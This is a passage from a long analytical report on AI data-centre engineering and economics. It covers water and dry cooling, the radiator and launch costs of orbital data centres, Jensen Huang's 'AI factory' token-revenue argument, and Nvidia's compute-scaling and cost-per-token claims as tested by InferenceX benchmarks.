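Many older buildings have no pipes for bringing water to the racks. An operator can install units that pass the coolant's heat into the room's air, but the existing air conditioning then has to remove that heat, which loses most of the benefit of warm water. Chu and colleagues expect this method to remain common for now because it is quick to install. They also say some operators will keep chillers as a backup, or because the same building holds older machines that need colder water.

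Each litre of water that evaporates takes away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing all the heat from one megawatt of computers for a year this way would take about 13 million litres. Nvidia says conventional sites with cooling towers use 2.6 million US gallons (9.8 million litres) per megawatt per year, and that its design can cut this to almost nothing in favourable climates. Both claims are physically reasonable, the first because it is comparable to the 13 million litres calculated above, and the second because dry coolers don't evaporate water.

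But Nvidia's comparison uses a high figure for water use at conventional sites, which works out at about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. Microsoft reported an average of 0.30 litres for its data centres in its 2024 financial year, and Amazon reported 0.15 for 2024. Companies like these, which are among Nvidia's largest customers, would save much less water per megawatt than the headline figure.

Dry cooling can also use more electricity, which many power stations consume water to generate. Das compared dry cooling with adiabatic cooling, which evaporates water into the incoming air to cool it before it reaches the radiator. Adiabatic cooling cut the electricity used for cooling by a median of 30 percent across the twelve locations. But it used between 8 and 56 gallons of water at the site for each kilowatt-hour saved, and it did not reduce total water use even when Das counted the water used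 to generate electricity. Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* recommends dry coolers for regions short of water. In the United States, though, some of the driest places are also among the hottest, so dry coolers often work poorly where saving water matters most.

### The size of a radiator in orbit

Fridman brought up data centres in orbit because Elon Musk had proposed them as a way around the shortage of electricity on Earth. Huang agreed that sunlight is available around the clock in some polar orbits. A satellite in such an orbit can follow the line between day and night and almost never enter the Earth's shadow. But according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Huang pointed out that there is "no conduction, no convection" in space and that operators would need "big, giant radiators".

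Conduction and convection both work inside a satellite, where pumps can still move coolant from a chip to an outside panel. The trouble starts at the panel's surface. On Earth the air touching a radiator carries the heat away, but in a vacuum the panel can lose heat only by giving off infrared radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well a surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and T is the temperature in kelvins. A panel at 45°C (about 318 kelvins) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 520 watts per square metre from each side, or 1,040 watts from both.

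At that rate, one Vera Rubin rack would need about 218 square metres of panel, a little less than a tennis court. A gigawatt would need 0.96 square kilometres. The main cooling system of the International Space Station can shed about 70 kilowatts, less than a third of the heat from one rack.

The panels also absorb sunlight, which delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre in orbit. A white coating that absorbs a fifth of it still takes in about 270. If one side of the panels faced the Sun, a gigawatt would need about 1.3 square kilometres instead. Turning the panels edge-on to the Sun would avoid most of this heating, but they would still absorb heat and reflected sunlight from the Earth, so the real area would be somewhat larger than the simple formula gives.

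Hotter panels can be smaller because the heat they radiate rises with the fourth power of their absolute temperature. At 80°C, radiating a gigawatt would take only about 0.63 square kilometres of panels. Nvidia's work on chips that tolerate warm coolant is therefore useful in orbit as well.

The solar panels would be bigger than the radiators. At 25 percent efficiency, a gigawatt would require nearly three square kilometres of them. There is room for both, since "space is big", as Huang told Fridman, but the cost of launching their weight is a harder problem. At an illustrative five kilograms per square metre, the radiators alone would weigh about 5,000 tonnes.

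### What has flown and what companies have announced

Huang thinks satellites that photograph the Earth are the right place for AI in orbit today. They collect far more image data than they can easily send down. A computer on board can compare each new image with earlier ones, discard whatever hasn't changed, and transmit the rest. This needs only a small computer and a small radiator.

In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud, which Nvidia supports, launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The company used it to run Google's Gemma language model and to train a very small model on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that a powerful GPU can work in orbit. An H100 draws about 700 watts at most, which a panel of less than one square metre can shed, so the satellite did not test the giant radiators. Starcloud eventually aims to build a five-gigawatt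 data centre with solar and cooling panels about four kilometres on each side.

In his March keynote, Huang announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin module, a computer for data centres in orbit. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), he called such data centres "very complicated to do" and said that Nvidia's engineers were still working out how to cool them. He spent less than a minute on the subject in a keynote of more than two hours.

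Google published a more detailed design, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. It would put Google's own AI chips on many separate satellites instead of one huge structure. An example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, close enough for laser links between them to carry data at the speeds AI requires. This is the communication problem from Amdahl's law again, but the computers must also stay in formation. Google also fired protons at one of its chips to imitate radiation in space. The memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to show errors only after nearly three times the dose Google expects over five years. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027.

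SpaceX has the largest plans. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Musk wrote in February that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts annually.

That ratio is very ambitious. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, so 100 kilowatts' worth of rack weighs 800 kilograms. That would leave only 200 kilograms of each tonne for nearly 100 square metres of radiator and 300 of solar panel. The radiators and panels could then weigh only about half a kilogram per square metre, even with nothing set aside for the rest of the satellite. SpaceX could make the computers much lighter, since they wouldn't need a steel cabinet built to stand on a floor, but it would have to save weight nearly everywhere.

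### The cost of computing in orbit

In a 2024 white paper, Starcloud made the most optimistic estimate. Counting only the costs that differ between Earth and orbit, it estimated that a 40-megawatt data centre would cost $167 million over ten years on Earth and $8.2 million in space. Most of the difference came from $140 million of electricity on Earth. But Starcloud assumed that the solar array would cost $2 million, or five cents per watt, that a single $5 million launch would carry everything, and that the satellite's structure would cost about the same as a building. The low figure for space depends mostly on these assumptions, and customers can't buy any of these things at those prices now.

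Google, in a more careful estimate, found that if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s, launching a kilowatt of capacity could cost about as much per year as supplying a kilowatt of power to a data centre on Earth. A rough calculation gives the same result. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of capacity weighs 10,000 tonnes and would cost $2 billion to launch at Google's price. Five years of electricity for a gigawatt on Earth costs about $2.6 billion at six cents per kilowatt-hour. At $3,000 per kilogram, which is nearer to present prices, the launch would cost $30 billion. These launch costs do not include building the satellites.

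Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space manufacturing company Varda, did include it in a public cost calculator. He estimated that a gigawatt in orbit would cost almost three times as much as the equivalent on Earth. His result depends heavily on the prices of launches and satellites, so it could change if SpaceX made both much cheaper.

Another problem for the optimists is that free sunlight saves only the electricity bill, which is a fairly small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Huang said in his keynote that a gigawatt site costs about $40 billion "even when you put nothing on it", and the chips are extra. The case for orbit would be stronger if companies could not get power or building permits on Earth at a reasonable price, because each year of waiting is a year without tokens to sell. Repairs weaken the case, since a technician can replace a failed tray in Memphis but not on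 a satellite. Huang said Nvidia's engineers were studying computers that would slow down as parts failed instead of stopping.

Musk predicted in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Huang declined to give a date when Fridman asked whether it was five, ten or twenty years away. He called himself "so much more practical" and said he would rather use the idle power on Earth first. Nvidia would sell the chips either way, so he has little reason to play down orbital data centres.

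## From retrieving files to generating tokens: the AI factory argument

Fridman asked Huang whether Nvidia might one day be worth $10 trillion. Huang replied that its growth was "in my mind, inevitable", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. He said this was because computers now work differently and serve a different purpose.

For most of their history, Huang said, computers fetched files that people had made in advance, like articles and songs. A search engine or a recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video on YouTube, decides which file to send. Generative AI instead composes its answer when someone asks. The answer depends on who is asking, what they said earlier and what the system has just looked up, so nobody could have stored it beforehand.

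Generating an answer takes far more computation than retrieving a saved one. Suppose a million people want to know what to cook with eggs, rice and spinach. A 300-token recipe is a little over a kilobyte of text, so sending everyone the same saved copy means transferring about 1.2 gigabytes, which costs around ten cents at typical cloud prices. Generating a separate recipe for each person, suited to their kitchen and allergies, takes 300 million tokens, or $900 at $3 per million.

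Reasoning and tool use require additional computation. In a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), Huang explained that a model must generate tokens to think and to write the commands that operate a web browser or another tool. He told Fridman that computing used to need a lot of storage and now needs a lot of computation.

"Warehouses don't make much money," Huang said, whereas a factory's output brings in revenue. He had made a similar case a year earlier in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025). He said computer companies had always sold to IT departments, whose budgets he put at about $1 trillion a year. AI would let them sell into the roughly $50 trillion he said companies spend on equipment and operations, including labour. On this view, a company buys an AI factory to make something it can sell, rather than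 as an overhead like a storage system.

### Where the words "factory" and "warehouse" come from

Huang did not invent the phrase "AI factory". Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School used it in their 2020 book *Competing in the Age of AI*. They meant the combination of data, algorithms and constant experiments that lets a company make millions of decisions automatically. One of their examples was the software that runs Google's advertising auctions. Such a factory produced predictions or decisions, which the company mostly used itself.

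By 2022 Huang was using "AI factory" for data centres that turn data into AI. The product is now tokens, which the owner can count and sell. The change is significant because Iansiti and Lakhani's factories included the kind of ranking and recommendation software that Huang classes as retrieval.

In 2009 two Google engineers, Luiz André Barroso and Urs Hölzle, described the "warehouse-scale computer", named for the size of the building, in *The Datacenter as a Computer*. They argued that engineers should design all the servers in a data centre as one machine, since a single search could keep many of them busy. Huang told Fridman that he used to picture a chip when he thought of a new product and now pictures "this giant gigawatt thing", with its own power and cooling. Google's engineers thought about computers in much the same way 17 years earlier, when the machines mainly served searches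 and web pages.

### Why some tokens cost more than others

Huang expects the market for tokens to divide into price tiers, as the iPhone market has. In Nvidia's transcript of his March keynote, he described a free tier and paid tiers at $3, $6, $45 and $150 per million tokens. The more expensive tiers offer larger models, longer inputs and faster answers. He said the $150 tier might exist "one day".

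The higher prices partly reflect cost. A Vera Rubin rack has to read nearly all of a 5-terabyte model for each round of tokens, but one round can produce a token for every user, so the users share the cost. The rack also has to read each user's KV cache. If each cache takes up 10 gigabytes (0.01 terabytes) and the memory delivers 1,400 terabytes per second, then:

tokens per second for each user = 1,400 / (5 + 0.01 × number of users)

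More users make each answer slower but raise the rack's total output. The last column below shows what the operator would have to charge to earn the same amount in each case.

| Users at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 70 | 105,000 | $3.00 |
| 500 | 140 | 70,000 | $4.50 |
| 100 | 233 | 23,300 | $13.50 |

The calculation covers only the time the rack spends reading memory, while a real rack also needs time for arithmetic and communication. It still shows why Huang called high volume and quick responses "enemies of each other". Raising the response speed from 70 to 233 tokens per second cuts the operator's output by more than three quarters.

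Long conversations are also expensive. If each user's cache took up 100 gigabytes, only 150 users would fit in the rack's spare memory. At 70 tokens per second each, the rack would produce 10,500 tokens per second in total, and the price would have to be $30. A fast service for very long documents could therefore cost $45 or more without an unusual profit margin.

An operator has to decide how much of its power to give to each tier. In his keynote example, Huang gave a quarter of the power each to free, medium, high and premium service, and said Vera Rubin would then bring in five times as much revenue as Blackwell. He called the example simplistic. It assumes the operator can sell everything the premium quarter produces, which not every company could. Just after the keynote, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said that a company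 with two thirds of its customers on the free tier shouldn't buy the fast Groq racks, because they would add expense and take power it could use to serve those customers.

Huang also calls tokens a commodity, which fits badly with the comparison to iPhones. Buyers of a commodity such as copper don't care who made it, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. Apple can charge more because nobody else sells iPhones. Tokens from the best closed models are more like iPhones, while tokens from open models, which any data centre can download and run, are more like copper. Huang said in September 2026 that open models had grown from about 20 percent of token use to about 70 percent since the start of the year. If he is right, most tokens now come from open models, where it is hardest to charge a premium.

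### A million tokens for $1,000

In the interview, Huang gave a price well above the highest in his keynote. He said that someone willing to pay $1,000 per million tokens was "just around the corner" and that the only question was when.

Some prices had already approached this level. In March 2025 OpenAI listed o1-pro, a model that spent extra computing on hard problems, at $600 per million output tokens. Anthropic began offering a faster version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model at $150 per million in February 2026, so the tier that Huang expected "one day" was on sale before his keynote. But such premiums can disappear quickly. OpenAI released o1-pro's successor, o3-pro, at $80 in June 2025. Someone may well pay $1,000 per million for the best tokens available at some point, but the same tokens would probably cost less a year later.

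The volume at such a price would probably be small. In his keynote Huang imagined a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million, and said that for a research team this was "not even a thing". Those tokens would cost $7,500 a day, or almost $1.9 million over 250 working days. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia pays its engineers "several hundred thousand dollars a year", so the tokens would cost several times the pay of the person using them. At $1,000 per million, the yearly bill would be $12.5 million.

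At 1,000 tokens per second, the speed for which Nvidia added the Groq chips, and $1,000 per million tokens, a continuous stream costs a dollar a second, or $3,600 an hour. An engineer on $400,000 a year costs about $200 an hour, so the stream would have to do the work of 18 engineers to pay for itself. It might do so briefly when a bank's payment system has failed or a trading firm needs an answer before its competitors, but hardly anyone would leave it running all day. Huang forecast only that somebody will pay this price, which seems likely, but it would probably have little effect on what a typical factory earns.

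### What a one-gigawatt factory could make

Huang claimed in the keynote that the output of a one-gigawatt factory would rise 350-fold in two years. Nvidia's transcript garbles the numbers as "2 million to 700,000,350 times increase". He must have said 700 million, which is 350 times 2 million. The unit is presumably tokens per second, since he was describing a "token generation rate".

A factory that ran at this rate all year would produce about 22 quadrillion (22 million billion) tokens. At $3 per million, they would sell for about $66 billion.

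In its description of the pod, published the same month, Nvidia put global token use at more than 10 quadrillion a year. A single site would therefore generate more than twice that figure. Nvidia's count is probably too low, because Google alone said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion a month, or nearly 16 quadrillion a year. One site would still generate more tokens than Google was processing, and Google's figure includes the tokens its models read, which take much less computing than the ones they write.

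The figure of 700 million tokens per second is physically possible. Nvidia's example campus allows about 156 kilowatts per GPU rack, so a gigawatt would run 6,400 racks, and each would have to produce 109,000 tokens per second. That is close to the 105,000 in the table for a rack with 1,500 users. But a rack that full serves each user slowly and has no room for another, and the factory would need all 6,400 racks to be this full at every hour of the year. In practice, demand drops when customers sleep, machines break, and operators reserve capacity for training and for customers who want faster answers. At 40 percent of the peak rate, the site would make 9 quadrillion tokens a year and earn $26 billion at the same price.

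The starting figure of 2 million is stranger. A gigawatt would run roughly 700,000 Hopper GPUs, the standard chip two years earlier, so each would produce only about three tokens per second. Companies would hardly have bought Hopper GPUs if that were normal. Huang must have chosen a large model and a high speed that the older machines can barely handle, which makes the improvement look much bigger than it would for an ordinary chatbot.

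Huang used very different numbers in his keynote a year earlier. In *GTC 2025 recap*, the supercomputing engineer Lockwood (2025) put Hopper at 2 million tokens per second per megawatt, a thousand times the rate Huang gave in 2026, and Blackwell at 9.2 million. Lockwood wrote that Huang's revenue sums "didn't actually add up" and tried to reconstruct what he had meant. In this reconstruction, a megawatt of Blackwell earns more than $2.5 billion a year. At that rate, a gigawatt would earn $2.5 trillion, which no company could collect. Such figures can be useful for comparing two machines on the same task, but they are a poor basis for a revenue forecast because a different choice of model or speed can change them a thousandfold.

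The factory argument also depends on enormous growth in demand. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the world will add 43 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息* (2026), a Chinese account of Huang's October interview with the investment podcast BG2. At Huang's rate, those sites could make about 950 quadrillion tokens a year. Even at a tenth of that rate, they would produce nine times Nvidia's figure for the whole world in March. Chatbot users can't read that much, but Huang expects agents to use most of it. Nvidia likewise predicts in its description of the pod that AI systems talking to one another will soon account for most tokens.

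### What it costs to build and to rent

High revenue per gigawatt doesn't show that an AI factory is profitable unless its costs are also counted. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objected that the way Huang presented the numbers made GPUs look like "literally money-printing devices" because it left out what the owner has to spend first.

Elsewhere, Huang told Stratechery that a one-gigawatt factory costs $50–60 billion, of which $15–17 billion pays for land, power and the building. The rest pays for computers, networks and storage. In his keynote earlier the same day, he said an empty site costs $40 billion over 15 years. Because that figure covers 15 years, it may include financing and running costs, but he didn't explain why it was higher than the $15–17 billion.

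Lockwood's own estimate was only about $10 billion, based on a 450-megawatt Microsoft site that cost $3.3 billion. This is almost certainly too low. Huang has said that a rack costs $4 million, according to Podcast Digest's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Building the Dynamo of the Intelligence Age*, a machine-written summary of one of his talks. At that price, 6,400 racks cost $26 billion, excluding the building, so Microsoft's $3.3 billion probably left out most of the computers. Lockwood was still right to ask about the cost, and the higher figure based on Huang's price strengthens the objection.

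In September 2026, Huang told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40–50 billion a year, 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. At those rates, the owner would recover the investment in little more than a year. Electricity costs about half a billion dollars a year, which hardly changes the payback time. Huang compared Nvidia's systems to commercial aircraft, which lenders accept as security because they know another airline will want them.

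For the tenant, a rent of $45 billion comes to about $2 per million tokens if the factory runs at Huang's peak rate all year, and about $4 if it runs at half that rate. Paying customers must cover both this rent and the free tier. At an average price of $3 per million tokens, the factory would have to run at 61 to 76 percent of its peak rate just to pay the rent.

Rents this high should not last in a competitive market. Suppose an investor borrows $50 billion at 10 percent interest and wants to repay it in five years, after which everything on the site is worthless. The yearly payment is:

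50 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $13.2 billion

With electricity, staff and repairs, the owner might need $15 billion a year. Anyone who could build a site for $50 billion could therefore charge a third of Huang's rent and still do well. Tenants pay more because few finished sites with power are available, and the high rents give other investors a strong reason to build.

Such rents would also be hard to reconcile with AI companies' revenue. In the BG2 interview, the investor Brad Gerstner estimated that the leading AI labs and some other model companies would take in about $200 billion in 2026, and said this would have to double in 2027, and double again after that, to justify the industry's spending. Huang answered that people put too much pressure on the labs, which account for only 25 to 30 percent of demand for computing. But if the labs took 30 percent of the 43 new gigawatts, a full year's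 rent at $40–50 billion per gigawatt would be $520–650 billion. That is more than the $400 billion Gerstner said was needed in 2027, and the labs would still have to pay for their existing computers and their staff. Either the average rent is well below Huang's figure, or the labs will take much less of the new capacity than he implied.

Podcast Digest also quotes Huang as saying that a $50 billion factory generates "300, $400 billion in intelligence". He may have meant the tokens' value to their users, which can be far higher than the price. A lawyer might save a day's work with a few dollars' worth of tokens, but the factory's owner receives only the few dollars. If Huang meant yearly sales, the factory would have to sell all 22 quadrillion tokens at an average of $14 to $18 per million, several times the $3 price of his cheapest paid tier.

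### Warehouses that made fortunes

Huang's contrast between warehouses that earn little and factories that earn a lot doesn't fit the history of the internet. Google's search business brought in about $198 billion in 2024, as much as Gerstner expected the leading AI labs to earn in 2026. Netflix, which sends out copies of films it has already made, took in $39 billion that year.

Huang gave a partial answer to Stratechery, saying that search was "a service that nobody paid for" because people seldom value information enough to buy it, whereas they will pay for a system that does their work. This is a sensible explanation of why companies can charge for coding agents, but it doesn't show that retrieval earns little, since advertisers paid for search.

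His argument is more convincing if it is limited to companies that lack the computers to meet demand. Netflix can't double its revenue by doubling its servers, because it already has enough to send a film to everyone who wants one. An AI company that turns customers away for lack of GPUs can sell more as soon as it gets them. Huang said in his keynote that OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position, and that their revenues would go up "if they could just get more capacity". More computers do bring such a company more revenue, but only while the shortage lasts, just as another furnace brings a steel mill more revenue only if it has orders to fill.

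The technical contrast between retrieval and generation is also less sharp than Huang made it sound to Fridman. Early chatbots often made things up, and Huang told Stratechery that the solution was reasoning and "retrieval, search". In a June 2026 interview with the Associated Press, he said that AI would guess less and research more by running its own searches and weighing several sources, according to 虎嗅网's *美联社最新访谈黄仁勋* (2026). An agent comparing grocery prices fetches dozens of pages before it starts writing its answer. It generates tokens to choose which pages to retrieve, and the tokens it generates next depend on what those pages contain.

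Nvidia is building its products accordingly. Huang warned in the keynote that storage systems are "going to get pounded" as agents start to query company databases much faster than people do. Nvidia now sells software that runs such queries on GPUs. Nestlé used it to refresh a database of orders and deliveries from 185 countries, and the job ran five times faster at 83 percent lower cost. The pod also has a storage rack for KV caches, which makes generating tokens cheaper by saving some results to fetch later. Nvidia says the rack allows up to five times as many tokens per second as traditional storage.

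The older kind of computing hasn't gone away either. Huang told the BG2 hosts that about a third of the computing market Nvidia serves consists of data processing, scientific simulation and established kinds of machine learning, including recommender systems and the models that card companies use to spot fraud. He said this part would grow by 30 to 40 percent a year even if there were no AI labs. These figures mean that much of Nvidia's business doesn't depend on the change from retrieval to generation.

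Huang is still right about the direction of change. Processors will take a growing share of what companies spend on computers, because a large model does hundreds of billions of calculations for every token, while a recommender system does a modest amount of arithmetic to choose a video. Storage will grow too, but more slowly.

### What could reverse the change

Huang told Fridman that computing would go back to retrieval only if generation proved "not effective". He said he would have changed his mind at any time in the past 10 or 15 years if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had stopped improving with scale or failed at some important kind of data. He added that the last five years had given him more confidence than the ten before.

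This is a fair test of the technology, and generation has passed it so far, but it is too easy a test for the business. Generation could work extremely well while small models on phones and laptops handle most everyday questions, leaving data centres only the harder ones. The cost of making a token is also falling quickly, and if competition forces operators to pass the savings on to customers, a factory could produce more every year and earn less. Neither case would mean a return to retrieving files, but both would hurt the owner of a $50 billion site.

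Huang told Klein that supply will overtake demand at some point, as it does in every market, though not in the next two or three years. He expects a period of "digestion" rather than a permanent decline. An owner who rents out a site at $45 billion a year would have recovered the investment long before the glut, but one who pays $50 billion for a site that opens just as the glut begins might have to wait many years.

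## A million times more computing in ten years, and tokens ten times cheaper each year

A factory with a fixed power supply can sell more tokens only if its computers produce more tokens per watt. When Fridman asked what might stop AI from scaling, Huang named power as one concern and gave figures to show how Nvidia deals with it, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. He said Moore's law would have improved computing about 100 times in the last ten years, but Nvidia "progressed and scaled up computing by a million times". He also said Nvidia raises tokens per second per watt by "orders of magnitude every single year". Its computers keep getting more expensive, he said, but the cost of a token is "coming down an order of magnitude every year".

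An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. To turn a ten-year gain into a yearly rate, take its tenth root:

1,000,000^(1/10) ≈ 4.0 and 100^(1/10) ≈ 1.6

A million-fold gain in ten years means that computing quadrupled every year, while Huang's version of Moore's law gives growth of about 60 percent a year. The claim about watts is much stronger than either. Even a tenfold gain every year would compound to ten billion-fold over a decade, so that claim can't describe the same ten years as the million-fold gain.

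### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, which gives a 32-fold gain in a decade. Huang's 100-fold gain requires a doubling every 18 months, the rate in a popular version of Moore's law that refers to a chip's performance instead of its transistor count.

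A week earlier, he had estimated a smaller gain from Moore's law. In Nvidia's transcript of his keynote, he says it would have made the Blackwell generation only about one and a half times as fast as Hopper, the generation before. At that rate, with a new generation every two years, speed would increase less than eightfold in ten years.

For a long time smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly:

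power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, they can lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4. The capacitance falls by the same factor, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often while using half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip does 2.8 times as much work with the same power.

This stopped working around 2005. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. If the voltage stays the same, doubling the number of transistors raises the chip's power by about 40 percent, even at the same frequency. To keep their chips from overheating, chipmakers largely stopped raising frequencies.

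Huang told Fridman that Moore's law has slowed "because Dennard scaling has slowed". The two trends are separate, and transistor counts kept rising for many years after 2005. But a chip with more transistors now needs more power and cooling to use them all, so Nvidia looks for gains in specialised circuits, numbers with fewer bits and larger systems.

### From one DGX-1 to a pod

In April 2016 Nvidia introduced the DGX-1, a computer for AI researchers with eight GPUs and a peak speed of 170 teraflops, or 170 trillion calculations per second. The Vera Rubin pod has 1,152 GPUs and a peak speed of 60 exaflops, which is 60 million teraflops. The ratio is about 353,000, and it has two parts:

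353,000 ≈ 144 (more GPUs) × 2,450 (more speed per GPU)

The 144 shouldn't count in a comparison with Moore's law, which is about single chips. Buying 144 times as many chips would give a customer 144 times as much computing without any progress in technology. The figure to compare with Huang's 100 is therefore 2,450.

Shorter numbers explain some of that too. The DGX-1's speed is for 16-bit numbers and the pod's is for 4-bit ones. That change accounts for a factor of about four, and probably more, because the circuits that multiply numbers shrink faster than the numbers do. Dividing by four leaves a gain of about 610 per GPU.

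A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. To store a model's parameters more accurately with so few values, Nvidia's 4-bit format gives every group of 16 parameters a shared scale factor. One group might cover values from −0.06 to 0.06 and the next from −3 to 3. Each scale factor takes up 8 bits, so the format averages 4.5 bits per parameter.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that Rubin GPUs can store each parameter as a 3-bit number, which picks one of eight values from a table shared by 512 parameters. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this would reduce the memory needed from about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format to about 1,090, or from six GPUs to four. Whether the answers would be as good depends on the model and on how carefully engineers choose the values. Nvidia can't repeat the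 fourfold reduction from 16 bits to 4, because that would leave only one bit per parameter.

Buyers care more about what they get for their money and electricity than about the speed of one GPU. Nvidia sold the DGX-1 for $129,000 and rated it at 3.2 kilowatts. For Vera Rubin, the last two rows of this table use one NVL72 rack, with a peak speed of 3.6 exaflops, 227 kilowatts of power and Huang's stated price of $4 million.

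| Peak speed in teraflops | DGX-1, 2016 | Vera Rubin, 2026 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 170 | 60,000,000 | 353,000 times | 3.6 times |
| Per GPU | 21 | 52,000 | 2,450 times | 2.2 times |
| Per $1,000 | 1.3 | 900 | 680 times | 1.9 times |
| Per kilowatt | 53 | 15,900 | 300 times | 1.8 times |

All of these gains come partly from using shorter numbers. Dividing by four to remove that effect leaves about 170 times per dollar and 75 times per kilowatt, somewhat above and below Huang's figure of 100. By these measures, Nvidia has roughly kept up with the old Moore's law, which is a considerable achievement at a time when chipmakers could no longer rely on smaller transistors, but the gains are far short of a millionfold.

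Huang's phrase "progressed and scaled up" suggests that he was counting bigger systems as well as better ones. Three pods would be enough to reach the millionfold increase. The video in his keynote ended with a larger figure, "40 million times more compute in just ten years", which Nvidia didn't explain. Matching 40 million DGX-1s would take about 1,900 NVL72 racks, somewhat more than the 1,536 in Nvidia's example campus, so the video may have been comparing a whole data centre with a single DGX-1. Both figures depend mostly on how much equipment customers now buy at once.

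### How InferenceX measures the cost of a token

Peak speed sets only an upper limit on how many tokens a machine can produce. Its actual output also depends on its memory, network and software, so the only way to know it is to run a model on the machine and count the tokens.

SemiAnalysis does this with an open-source test, InferenceMAX, later renamed InferenceX. Nvidia cites it to support the claim that its GB300 rack, the later version of Grace Blackwell, delivers 50 times better performance per watt than the H200, a Hopper GPU, at a 35 times lower cost per token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the February 2026 round, which used nearly 1,000 GPUs of many types from Nvidia and AMD. The main model tested was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and the round also included OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b.

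The testers send each machine random text of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens, and have the model write 1,000 tokens in reply. They gradually increase the number of simultaneous requests, recording how fast each user gets tokens and how many each GPU makes in total. The cost then follows from SemiAnalysis' estimate of what it costs to own and run the machine:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per GPU × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

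The cost of a token depends heavily on the speed each user gets. *InferenceX Articles*, a collection by SemiAnalysis, describes a set-up in which raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. If the GPU cost $2.36 an hour, a million tokens would cost 11 cents at the slower speed and $3.28 at the faster one.

The measured gap between two machines therefore depends on the speed at which they are compared. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks made 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper at 40 tokens per second per user, but 65 times as many at 116. Hopper is close to its limit at 116 and can serve very few users at once. As an older machine nears its top speed, its total output falls towards zero, so the newer machine's lead becomes almost arbitrarily large.

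The figures of 50 and 35 come from that fast end of the range. In its February announcement, Nvidia wrote "up to" in front of both and said the largest savings were at low latency, meaning fast responses. A month later, its description of the Nvidia pod left out "up to". The comparison is relevant to coding agents, which benefit from fast responses. But a company that runs a chatbot at 40 tokens per second should expect a figure closer to 10 than 35.

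AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, objected to the settings behind the chart in Huang's keynote. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) points out that the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction, while Hopper used 8-bit numbers. Multi-token prediction lets a model propose several tokens at once and then check them together. AMD said that with 8-bit numbers and no multi-token prediction on either side, its MI355X made tokens more cheaply than the GB300 at speeds above 60 tokens per second per user.

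The number format explains little of the GB300's lead over Hopper. Patel and colleagues measured up to 100 times more output per GPU when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers, and up to 65 times more when both machines used 8-bit numbers. Their Hopper baseline also used multi-token prediction. AMD's comparison with its own chip is reasonable as a test of hardware, but it excludes methods that leading AI companies use. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's software performed poorly when they combined several of these methods.

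Their test has its own weaknesses. To check that faster settings don't spoil the answers, they used school mathematics problems that good models nearly always solve, so a slight loss of quality would be hard to see. They also stopped the machines from reusing text they had already processed, which makes tokens look more expensive than they often are in practice. Nvidia and AMD lent machines, and their engineers helped tune them. The companies' involvement isn't a serious problem, since the code is public and other companies have reproduced the results.

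Software can also lower costs a great deal without new chips. Multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens from $2.35 to 11 cents for DeepSeek R1 on the GB300 at 150 tokens per second per user. Huang said in his keynote that new software had raised the average speed on one unchanged system from 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000. Nvidia deserves credit for writing much of this software, but the model's developers have to build in multi-token prediction during training.

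### Later tests with agents, Rubin and rival chips

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including the pauses while the agents wait for tools. The typical request has 140,000 input tokens, nearly all of which the machine has already processed and can keep in its KV cache.

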